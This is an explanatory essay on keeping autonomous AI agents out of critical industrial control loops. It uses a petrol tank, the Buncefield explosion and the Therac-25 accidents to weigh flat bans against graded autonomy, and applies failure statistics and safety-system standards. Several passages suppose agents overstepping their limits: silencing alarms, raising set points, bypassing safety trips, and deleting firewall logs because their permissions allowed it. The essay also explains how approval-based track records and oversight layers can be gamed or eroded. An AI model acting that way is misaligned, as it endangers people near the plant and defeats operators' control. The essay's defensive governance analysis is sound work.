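# Keeping autonomous AI agents out of critical control loops

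## What is a control loop, and how could an AI agent enter one?

A control loop is a cycle of measuring a process, deciding on a correction and acting on the process. Power grids, refineries, waterworks, payment systems and nuclear forces depend on them. The action may be opening a circuit breaker in a power grid, making a ledger entry in a payment system or issuing a launch order in a nuclear force. The actuator is whatever carries out the decision. Most loops can fail without much lasting damage, but a critical control loop is one whose failure can cause mass, lasting or irreversible harm.

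Until recently, people or fixed programs made all the decisions in control loops. AI agents could now make some of them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools without a person directing each step. Governments and plant operators therefore have to decide whether to keep agents out of some loops entirely, and which actions would have to be listed in a ban. The example of a single storage tank illustrates most of the difficulty.

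### A tank and its two valves

A control loop can regulate the level in a petrol tank that a pipeline fills and customers draw from. A sensor measures the level. A controller, which is a small industrial computer, compares it with the set point (the level the operators want) and works out how far to open the valve on the fill line. The valve moves, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same chain and says such loops have cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes.

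The deciding step can be very simple. Suppose the set point is 70% full, and the controller uses this rule:

valve opening (%) = 50 + 5 × (70 − level)

When the level is at 70%, the valve is half open, which we assume is just enough to replace what customers draw. If the level drops to 66%, the valve opens to 70%. If it climbs to 80%, the valve closes completely. Operators watch this on a screen, where they can also move the set point or adjust the rule. Loops can also be nested. A depot-wide loop that tracks expected deliveries might raise or lower the tank's set point, and the tank's controller would then adjust the valve to match.

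The control rule depends on the sensor reading, so if the sensor sticks at 66%, the valve stays 70% open until petrol runs over the top. Engineers therefore add a safety function, an action that brings the process to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. *Separating process control and safety systems*, an article by engineer Scott Hayes in Control Engineering, describes a similar tank whose overflow protection has its own level sensor, logic and valve. This protection might trip at 90% and shut off the inflow. The separate parts make up a safety-instrumented system (SIS), which plays no part in holding the level at 70%. The SIS is there for the rare occasions when the ordinary loop fails, and safety standards grade how reliably it must work then.

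Separate parts can still fail together. Hayes imagines that someone reduces the tank's capacity and nobody corrects the range on either sensor. Both sensors are then wrong, even if they use different technology and different people calibrated them.

Something worse happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, describes a tank of 6 million litres with a level gauge and an independent high-level switch. At 03:05 the gauge's display went flat while petrol kept flowing in. All three of the gauge's alarms relied on that stuck reading, so none sounded. The switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it didn't work because the installers had left off the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. They apparently thought the padlock was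 an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to spill at 05:37. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded shortly after 06:00, injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

The gauge at Buncefield did not command anything. It put a number on a screen, and the staff relied on its alarms.

### What makes an agent different from a controller

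The tank's rule is fixed logic. An engineer wrote it, the same reading always produces the same valve position, and a tester can try every level from empty to full.

A small predictive model is less transparent because nobody wrote out its rule line by line, but it is still narrow. It takes a set list of inputs and gives one kind of answer. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, notes that some modern controllers run lightweight pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. At the tank, such a model might flag that the level sensor has started to drift.

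An AI agent has a goal and a set of tools, and decides for itself which tools to use and in what order. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from four other countries, lists the parts: a goal such as minimising a server's downtime, a model that picks actions, access to tools, and permission to use them. Unlike generative AI on its own, which produces text or images for people to use, an agent takes actions. The newest official US definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), covers "SI agents" (SI stands for super intelligence) and refers to tools that allow "a range of discretionary actions".

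That discretion is the problem in the tank example. Given the goal of never running short of petrol, an agent might bring a delivery forward. It might also raise the set point, silence a nuisance alarm or rewrite the controller's rule, if its tools allow it. A tester can't work through those possibilities in order, as they could with tank levels from 0 to 100%.

People use the term "AI agent" loosely, though, and a ban has to account for that. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that multiple "AI agents" now directly control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These are controllers that learned by trial and error, first on a simulator of the plant. They are very different from a language model choosing among tools, but they do decide and act without a person directing each step. Early results show 10 to 15% less use of steam and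 of amine, the solvent that absorbs the gas, and a ban broad enough to cover these controllers would give up those savings.

The word "AI" is an even worse basis for a rule. CISA counts fixed "ladder logic" (a standard way of programming industrial controllers) and one class of safety-instrumented systems as AI that does not use machine learning. A flat ban on "AI" under that definition could outlaw the shutdown that protects the tank.

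### Five roles at the tank

What an agent can do depends first on its access. Read access lets it see the level, the alarms and the logs. Write access is the technical ability to change a setting or issue a command. The table sorts five possible roles by the access each needs and by whether a ban on commands from AI agents would cover it.

| Role | At the tank | Access | Would a ban on commands cover it? |
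|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Studies level readings and maintenance logs | Read | No |
| Advising an operator | Suggests closing the valve; the operator decides and acts | Read | No |
| Proposing a command | Prepares "close valve", which cannot run until a person approves it | Write, behind an approval step | Depends on the wording |
| Commanding the valve | Opens or closes the valve, or moves the set point | Write | Yes |
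| Changing the program or shutdown settings | Rewrites the controller's rule, or moves the 90% trip level | Write, to the logic itself | Yes |

CISA's example of the first role is a system that uses read-only access to plant data to predict when equipment will need maintenance. An agent in the second role needs no more access, but it can have wider effects because an operator who trusts its bad advice will move the valve for it. At Buncefield, a device that could not issue commands still helped cause a disaster. A ban on commands does not prevent this kind of indirect influence.

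Whether a ban covers the third role depends on what "command" means. Under human authorisation, a person approves one specific action, which cannot happen without that approval. A strict ban could still forbid the agent to send the approved command and require the operator to enter it by hand. A looser ban would treat the approved command as the operator's own.

Changing the set point should be treated like commanding the valve, even though the agent never commands the valve directly. If the agent raises the set point from 70% to 95%, the controller will overfill the tank until the shutdown trips. A ban that covered only valve commands would not prevent this.

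Agents already command equipment in research settings. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system in which each factory module has its own tool server, which agents built on large language models use to call the module's functions. These agents can work out why something failed and reroute production without failure-handling rules written in advance by an engineer. An agent can also enter a control loop as a security tool. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that watches an industrial network for intruders. It reads six packet counts and then decides whether to reboot a live process. A reboot interrupts the control loop even when its purpose is defensive, and NIST warns that rebooting is usually not an acceptable response in OT.

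Kersting and Benndorf (2026) demonstrate the fifth role in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*. They built a working assistant that writes programs for a sorting machine, which pushes coloured metal discs off a conveyor belt. The assistant's access rises in four steps: giving advice, writing code, compiling it, and deploying it to the controller. An engineer triggers the compilation and must explicitly confirm the deployment. This human approval step is odd because a single confirmation covers every cycle that the new program will ever run. The engineer also can't learn much from a successful compile about what the program will do. Kersting and Benndorf say that checking this takes tests with real hardware or an expert's review.

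Changes to the shutdown settings seem the most dangerous. If an agent moved the trip level from 90% to 110%, nothing at the tank would look different until it overflowed. An agent with access to both the control and safety systems could also make such a change by accident. Hayes warns that an engineer working on ordinary control is more likely to alter a safety protection inadvertently when both systems share one programming environment.

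Letting agents control the ordinary valve but not the shutdown might be right for many tanks, but an agent's mistakes at the valve can still make an overflow more likely. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, points out that failures in ordinary control can raise the demand on the safety system, and with it the overall chance that the safety system fails when it is needed. Suppose the shutdown fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If it has to act once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If an agent's mistakes mean it has to act once a month, the tank overflows about once in eight years.

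### Where the agent sits on the network

Industrial engineers often describe a plant's network in layers, using a scheme called the Purdue model. CISA's version runs from level 0 to level 5, and the tank fits into it like this:

- Level 0, field devices: the level sensor and the valve.
- Level 1, local controllers: the computer that runs the valve rule.
- Level 2, local supervision: the operator's screen and the system behind it.
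- Level 3, site-wide supervision: the database of past readings, and the systems that plan work across the depot.
- Levels 4 and 5, business networks: orders, invoices and company-wide analysis.

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. A ban would be simpler if it only had to draw a line between levels 3 and 4.

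But a level describes where software sits, not what it can change. An agent on the business network with a password that lets it move the set point is inside the tank's control loop. A drift detector at level 1 that can only raise a flag is outside the loop, or at least can't issue commands in it. Agents also tend to have broader permissions than their tasks require. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent with broad write access that installs security patches. When a user outside the privileged IT group asks it to patch the company's machines and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Similarly, an agent that installs controller updates at a depot could also replace the valve rule.

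### Exclusion zones, off switches and advice to be careful

An exclusion zone is a defined set of actions or devices that no AI agent may command. A narrow one for the tank might bar agents from the shutdown valve, its trip level and the programs on both controllers. A wider one would add the fill valve and the set point. In both cases the fixed logic still runs the tank, so people don't have to run it by hand. NIST notes that some processes need automatic controllers because people cannot react fast or consistently enough.

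An off switch is a different kind of protection because it assumes that the AI is already in control. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original version of Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return to human control within a reasonable time. NIST, NSA and CISA also include "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity" among the ten voluntary practices they recommend for training and evaluating SI agents. An off switch only helps if somebody knows to use it. At Buncefield, two and a half hours passed between the display freezing and the first spill, which was plenty of time to stop the flow, but the control room supervisor did not know anything was wrong. In a loop that cycles in milliseconds, there may be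 no time for a person to intervene.

Most of the official language is weaker than either. CISA advises operators to "limit active control" of operational technology (OT) by AI without a human in the loop, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. CISA comes closest to an exclusion zone in saying that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, but its guidance is voluntary and each operator decides what counts as a safety decision.

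Montana's lawmakers reached a similar result, removing the off-switch requirement from their bill before it passed. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. A depot could comply in full and still give an agent control of both of the tank's valves.

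## When does a flat ban make more sense than case-by-case approval?

Under Montana's law, each deployer decides how much an agent may do. A flat ban removes that choice by forbidding any agent to issue a given command, however good its record. A ban would be excessive for most actions at a petrol tank, because an operator can soon correct a badly set valve. The argument for a ban has to rest on features that only a few actions have.

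### Six tests

The candidates are:

- Irreversibility: can anyone undo the action, and at what cost?
- Worst outcome: how much harm could a single mistake do?
- Time to correct: how long is there to notice the mistake and put it right before the harm is done?
- Spread: would the failure stay at one site, or bring down other systems that depend on it?
- Correlated failure: would many copies of one model make the same mistake at once?
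- Lack of experience: are there enough comparable decisions to estimate how often the agent fails?

A mistaken nuclear launch order does badly on all six, a small refundable payment on almost none, and grid operations vary a lot.

The most developed argument for a ban is based on irreversibility. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose giving AI no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or energy controls, and almost no ability to expand its own powers without outside approval. They argue that keeping these powers away from AI is much easier than proving that an AI system will always be correct. That seems right, though their formal "theorem" adds little because it more or less assumes that humans keep control of whatever the AI may not touch. They acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated their model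 on a real sector.

Irreversibility can't justify a ban by itself, because almost everything is irreversible in some trivial sense. Shu and Wei therefore count only decisions with a large expected cost of reversal, which brings in the second test as well. Their examples include the use of force, large financial liquidations and the shutdown of critical infrastructure. The last example is awkward because a shutdown is often the safe action, and failing to shut down can be just as permanent. Whoever writes a ban has to ask what happens if the agent acts wrongly and what happens if nothing acts at all.

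Correlated failure is easy to underrate because it can leave the average unchanged. Suppose 1,000 depots each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious spill in any year. If the spills are independent, there will be about one a year, and neighbouring fire services can help. If every depot runs the same model with the same flaw, there might be 999 years without a spill and then 1,000 spills at once, which no fire service could handle. The long-run average is one a year in both cases.

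### What a clean record can show

The last test, lack of experience, is the one where arithmetic helps most. Suppose an agent has made n decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% convention, the highest failure rate still consistent with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

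(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Doctors use it for questions such as what they can infer about a surgeon's next operation from a "still-perfect" record.

A hundred clean decisions therefore rule out failure rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calculates that ten clean decisions can't exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. Ten trials are too few to distinguish an agent that fails that often from one that never fails, though this doesn't mean that a quarter of future decisions will fail.

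Now put some money on it. Suppose that letting an agent make a certain decision is worth $5,000 each time, and that a failure would cost $10 billion. (Both figures are invented.) The agent breaks even when

p × $10 billion = $5,000

which is a failure rate of 5 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher takes 3 ÷ 0.0000005, or 6 million failure-free decisions.

Whether it is feasible to collect a record of 6 million decisions depends on how often the decision comes up. It would take 69 days at one decision a second, 11 years at one a minute, and 685 years at one an hour. A fast, routine loop could therefore produce the record quickly, but there is no way to collect it for a decision that comes up a few times a year.

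Even if the agent breaks even on average, the risk is still large. With a million such decisions a year, it would earn $5 billion and have a 39% chance of causing at least one $10 billion disaster. Shu and Wei use the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for the accumulated risk of N actions, which shows that very low error rates still add up over enough actions.

The operator may not bear the full loss from a failure. A company worth $1 billion can't lose $10 billion, so for its owners the break-even failure rate is ten times higher, and 600,000 decisions without a failure would be enough. That is a good reason not to let operators set their own threshold.

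### Why 6 million may not be enough

The rule of three assumes that decisions are independent and made under the same conditions the agent will face later. Real records fall short of this in several ways.

Nobody can collect the evidence by letting an untested agent risk $10 billion in each test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calculates how many test cases are needed to demonstrate a low failure rate, and recommends combining such tests with simulation. But a simulated depot contains only the faults its builders thought to include.

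The other option is to let the agent work under supervision and count the decisions that a human approves. Taneja and Weber's company, Pheo, makes software that does this for agents running commands on computers. They acknowledge that if the reviewer was catching the bad commands, a clean record reflects the reviewer's work and is little evidence of how the agent would behave alone.

Their counting rule also lets any agent pass eventually by luck if it can keep trying. For ordinary commands, they suggest requiring 59 clean approvals in a row, enough to exclude a 5% failure rate, with the count returning to zero after any rejection. By their own formula, an agent that fails 5% of the time would reach 59 after 392 reviews on average.

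*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to decide when to stop testing. It puts an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. But the test tasks have to come from the same mix as the real ones, or from a mix that differs in a known way, and an emergency is likely to break that condition.

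Some failures also take several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task where an agent has failed all ten tries at each step in testing. The agent could then make at least 169 attempts with its chance of completing the task still below 1% if every failed attempt sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. At the tank, an agent might silence an alarm one week and raise the set point the next. If nobody restores the alarm in between, the second figure is the relevant one.

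Attackers make case-by-case approval even harder because they pick the inputs on which the agent fails. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a certification scheme that avoided false assurance only by certifying nothing, although its target was to certify at least 80% of clean cases.

Running a thousand copies of an agent doesn't build a track record a thousand times faster. If the copies all meet the same 6,000 situations, their combined record is much closer to 6,000 decisions than to 6 million.

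### Compared with what?

The calculation so far unfairly assumes that the alternative to the agent is perfect. Under a ban, a person or fixed logic makes the decision instead. Buncefield had both, and a tank still overflowed.

Suppose q is the failure rate of whoever or whatever decides now, and the $5,000 is what the agent saves compared with them, not counting accidents. The agent is then worth using if its own failure rate, p, is below q plus 5 in 10 million.

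| Failure rate of the current decision-maker | Agent breaks even at | Failure-free decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 in 10 million | 6 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.1 in 10 million | 5.9 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 15 in 10 million | 2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 105 in 10 million | 290,000 |

A reliable shutdown system hardly changes the answer, but an error-prone human does. An operator in the bottom row loses an average of $100,000 per decision and should change something soon, although better fixed logic might be safer than an agent.

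The comparison is also uneven because the agent's figure is a pessimistic upper limit, while the human's is usually an average. Winkler and colleagues illustrate the problem with contrast media, substances that radiologists give patients before a scan. In their example, the old medium causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one is given to 167 patients without any reactions. By the rule of three, the new medium's risk could be as high as 1.8%, which is 12 times the old risk, so a doctor who compared the two numbers would reject the new medium even though no patient in the trial reacted to it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that mixing the rule of three with other estimates can make comparisons incoherent.

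Winkler and colleagues would start from a reasonable prior belief and update it. If doctors expect the new medium to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure it is less than five times as risky, the 167 clean cases lower their estimate of its risk to 0.022%, far below the risk of the old medium.

This method is better for choosing between two options, but it relies heavily on the starting belief. A new contrast medium may well resemble the old one, but it's much less clear what an AI agent resembles. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would reach the break-even point, on average, after 2 million clean decisions instead of 6 million. Someone who began with more faith in the agent might need hardly any. If the case for letting an agent into a critical loop depends mainly on what its supporters believed beforehand, a regulator has good reason to refuse.

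### Rules and standards

Case-by-case approval might cost too much to run, even if it would give better answers. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the classic economic analysis. Under a rule, such as "No agent may command the shutdown valve," lawmakers decide what is required before people act. Under a standard, such as Montana's requirement for a "reasonable" risk management policy, a court or regulator decides afterwards.

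Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each operator has to guess what they require and somebody has to work it out again in each dispute. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same question comes up many times. If operators at a thousand depots all need to know whether an agent may change the trip level, it takes less work to answer once. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

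Timing matters even more when the harm is catastrophic. If a regulator decides only after the explosion that an operator's policy was unreasonable, the decision comes too late to protect that depot. Fear of the penalty should still make operators careful beforehand, but less so if the damage would bankrupt them anyway. Operators also know more about their plants than the regulator does, and a standard lets them use that knowledge to argue for whatever suits them.

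A flat ban may also hold up better over time. Shu and Wei describe how limits on AI could erode: an organisation automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then gives the system broader access to tools, then lets it handle exceptions. Each step brings a definite saving and seems to add very little risk. They offer no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and under a flat ban somebody at least has to notice the step that breaks it.

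A flat ban fits some cases badly. A broad ban gives up savings like those at Aramco's gas plant, and a narrow one can leave gaps such as the set point. Kaplow argues that choosing a rule over case-by-case approval doesn't determine how simple the rule must be. A rule could, for example, let an agent close the shutdown valve but never open it. Adding detail improves the fit, but operators have to understand every exception and inspectors have to check it.

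### The case for graded autonomy

The main alternative is to match the agent's freedom to the consequences of each task. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make this case for embodied AI, meaning robots and other AI with a physical body, in critical infrastructure. They distinguish four modes of oversight:

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing routinely; preset safety limits and fallbacks apply | Balancing a grid's load within milliseconds; stopping cascading electrical failures |
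| Human on the loop | Supervise, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and thresholds for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

A plant could use several of these at once and switch between them. Sharma and Pursiainen accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They keep high-consequence decisions with humans.

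There is also a good argument against relying on people alone. In a crisis, AI may fail because events have gone beyond anything in its training, but stress and information overload degrade human judgement at the same time. A ban therefore leaves the decision to people when their judgement may be at its worst.

The top row of the table conflicts with one of the six tests. Having no time to correct an error seems to be a reason to keep agents out, but Sharma and Pursiainen see it as a reason for full automation, because people are too slow. Both views are partly right, but a third option is automation without an agent. A tank's overflow protection, for example, is automatic and faster than any operator, and it contains no agent. When time is short, fixed logic is a better choice than people or agents if engineers can write down the right response in advance, but the cases where they can't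 are harder.

The paper offers little evidence on the question of commands. It is conceptual and gives no failure rates, and its sector-by-sector recommendations are mostly about robots that inspect pylons, pipes and cables, carry hospital supplies or spray crops. An inspection drone that misreads a crack is very different from an agent that opens breakers.

Graded schemes also differ in what they allow at the highest level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a level at which agents may take irreversible actions unsupervised if people have set the goals and constraints beforehand. Shu and Wei would forbid this. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from the freedom to carry it out alone, so an agent might be allowed to propose closing a valve but never to close it.

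A flat ban can be expressed as an extreme case of graded autonomy. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent may act only if the probability that the action is properly authorised exceeds a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. If the threshold for the worst actions is higher than any available evidence can reach, those actions are banned. The remaining difference is that nobody on site can lower the threshold under a flat ban, whereas under graded autonomy the operator often can, possibly in the middle of the night with the plant down and customers complaining.

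A short list of banned actions, with graded autonomy for everything else, seems best. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) similarly proposes excluding uses of AI that fail minimum constraints before comparing the rest. Taneja and Weber's software already works roughly this way. It sorts commands into 33 classes, and in 13 of them, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, an agent can never earn the right to act alone.

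The argument for a flat ban is strong only when the harm is so large, and the decision so infrequent, that no achievable record could show that mistakes are rare enough. One justification for a ban is that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". That is true, but the same reasoning would also rule out surgery. Hospitals let surgeons do irreversible things because the surgeons' records show that mistakes are rare.

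### Should a ban expire?

A ban that rests partly on a lack of evidence should be open to change when evidence arrives. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that accountable people decide in advance which decisions an AI system may never take, write them down, and revisit them as evidence and conditions change. It also recommends narrowing a system's authority when the evidence weakens, so a review could extend a ban as well as relax it.

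A fixed review date makes more sense than automatic expiry, with the ban staying in force unless someone shows why it should be lifted. Five years without an accident under a ban provide almost no evidence of what agents would have done, because no agent was in control.

The evidence could come from simulation, from less dangerous plants, or from running the agent on live data without write access, so that it only records what it would have done. This last method is cheap and safe, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the agent's actions, or how the agent would have dealt with that response. At one decision a minute, the record also takes 11 years to build, and if the developer replaces the model every year, the count restarts each time unless someone can show that the old record still applies.

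For actions that do badly on the six tests, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the agent to have write access. A regulator that wrongly keeps a ban can lift it later, at a loss to society of $5,000 per decision in the example, but one that wrongly lifts a ban may be unable to correct the mistake. At a million decisions a year, though, the loss from the ban comes to $5 billion annually. If the people or fixed logic now in charge have a bad record, the regulator should also have to justify keeping them there. For ordinary, reversible actions, the burden should fall on whoever wants to forbid them.

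An applicant might do better to reduce the worst possible loss than to build a longer safety record. If stronger containment, smaller tanks or more distance from houses cut that loss from $10 billion to $10 million, the break-even failure rate rises to 5 in 10,000. Showing that the agent fails less often than that takes only 6,000 decisions without a failure, or about eight months at one an hour.

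## What do safety-system standards say about AI in safety functions?

Engineers have an agreed way of deciding whether a shutdown system is reliable enough to prevent a fault from causing an explosion. In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Lundteigen (2026), in the textbook chapter *Functional Safety*, calls IEC 61508 the manufacturers' standard and IEC 61511 the end users' standard. A manufacturer certifies a safety controller under IEC 61508, and a plant owner then follows IEC 61511 when building that controller into a safety-instrumented system (SIS).

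Both standards predate AI agents. The little they contain about AI is easy to misread and matters less for agents than their older rules on independence.

### How reliable does a shutdown have to be?

The work begins with a hazard analysis. In a widely used method called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people who design, run and maintain the plant ask, section by section, what would happen if a flow or pressure were higher or lower than intended. They estimate how often each dangerous event would occur and how bad it would be. If the risk is more than the company or the regulator accepts, the plant needs extra layers of protection.

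In a vessel of pressurized gas, for example, the ordinary control system keeps the pressure at its set point. If that fails, the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts the inlet valve. If the SIS fails too, a relief valve opens and lets gas out. A simple spring mechanism holds the relief valve shut, so it works without electricity or software.

The safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably a safety function must work. If the function has to act less than once a year, the measure is its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed.

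| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Accidents become rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A shutdown that fails once in 200 demands (0.005) is in SIL 2. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it. Functions that act more often have a separate scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

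A plant can rarely establish a SIL from its own record. By the rule of three, showing that a shutdown meets SIL 3 would take 3,000 failure-free demands, or 30,000 years at one demand every ten years. Engineers instead calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the parts. Because this calculation leaves out design mistakes, they also have to follow design rules that get stricter as the SIL rises. Lundteigen gives the example of an ABB safety controller for which engineers may write safety programs in a text-based language only if they don't use loops.

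### Proof tests and hidden faults

A shutdown valve can seize up without anyone noticing, because the plant may not need it to move for years. Plants therefore run proof tests, in which someone simulates the dangerous condition and checks that the valve closes.

Suppose hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per year and the tests are T years apart. At a time t after a test, the chance that the system has a hidden fault is about λt. The average over the whole interval is

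(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The probability of failure is the failure rate times half the test interval, because a fault that appears between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With a failure rate of 0.01 a year and yearly tests, the probability is 0.005. With a test every two years it is 0.01, which is only SIL 1.

The formula assumes that every test finds every fault and leaves the system in working order. Real tests don't always do both, as at Buncefield, where the test lever was left unlocked.

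Proof tests suit parts that wear out. They are much less informative about software, because a design mistake is present from the first day and the program passes every test that doesn't trigger it. The problem is greater for AI models. Simulating the same overpressure every year would show that the model still handles that overpressure, but not much else.

AI can also weaken a shutdown system indirectly. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, suggest that AI assistants could help to classify equipment failures, which is slow and repetitive work. But plants use those classifications to recalculate the probability of failure, and they may test less often if the result looks good. Suppose dangerous faults occur 0.02 times a year and the assistant labels half of them harmless. The plant calculates a failure probability of 0.005 and continues with yearly tests.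 The true figure is 0.01, so the shutdown system no longer meets SIL 2.

### What happens if one agent can reach two layers?

Some invented but realistic figures show why the standards care so much about independence. Suppose ordinary control lets the vessel's pressure get too high 0.1 times a year, the SIS fails on 0.005 of demands, and the relief valve fails on 0.01. The vessel then bursts at a rate of

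0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per year

That is 5 in a million, or once in 200,000 years.

Multiplying like this is legitimate only if the layers fail independently. Now give one agent write access to both ordinary control and the SIS. Perhaps it wrongly concludes that the pressure sensors are reading high, so it raises the pressure and bypasses the trip for the same reason. If it does this whenever control fails, the SIS contributes nothing:

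0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

The vessel now bursts once in 1,000 years, 200 times as often as before. The factor of 200 is the protection that the SIS used to provide, so the increase would be larger with a better SIS. If the SIS had failed on only 0.0005 of demands, the same agent would have made bursts 2,000 times as frequent.

It may seem unfair to assume that the agent disables the SIS every time. But it doesn't have to do so very often:

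| Share of control failures in which the agent also disables the SIS | Bursts per million years | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Same |
| 1% | 15 | 3 times worse |
| 10% | 105 | 21 times worse |
| All | 1,000 | 200 times worse |

An agent confined to ordinary control would have to cause 20 dangerous failures a year, rather than one every ten years, to be as bad as the case in the bottom row. This arithmetic starts to become inaccurate at 20 failures a year, but operators would surely remove the agent before it reached that rate. The layers an agent can reach therefore matter far more than moderate differences in how often it makes mistakes.

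Under IEC 61511, a plant can't assume that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record, unless that system itself meets the standard. The standard also requires the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate enough that a failure in ordinary control doesn't compromise it.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the best-known example of what can happen when designers remove independent protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account in 1993.

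The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the target was not in place, the strong beam could reach the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

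In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed the correction, and the patient received an overdose. A different bug caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. A counter went back to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, which made the software skip a safety check.

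The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler bug. When its users triggered the bug, the machine blew fuses and nobody received an overdose. Accident history rarely offers such a good comparison of the same mistake with and without independent protection, but this one involves only two models from one manufacturer, and neither contained any AI.

In its safety analysis, AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, apparently counting only hardware faults. Such an impressive number can hide a shared cause of failure. The earlier machine's good record was also misleading, because its interlocks had been stopping the software's mistakes. A human reviewer who catches an unreliable agent's mistakes can likewise give it a clean record.

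### Does "not recommended" mean forbidden?

Part 3 of IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, covers software and grades techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). People often cite one line of one table as its position on AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the usual summary that AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and that the standard is neutral at SIL 1.

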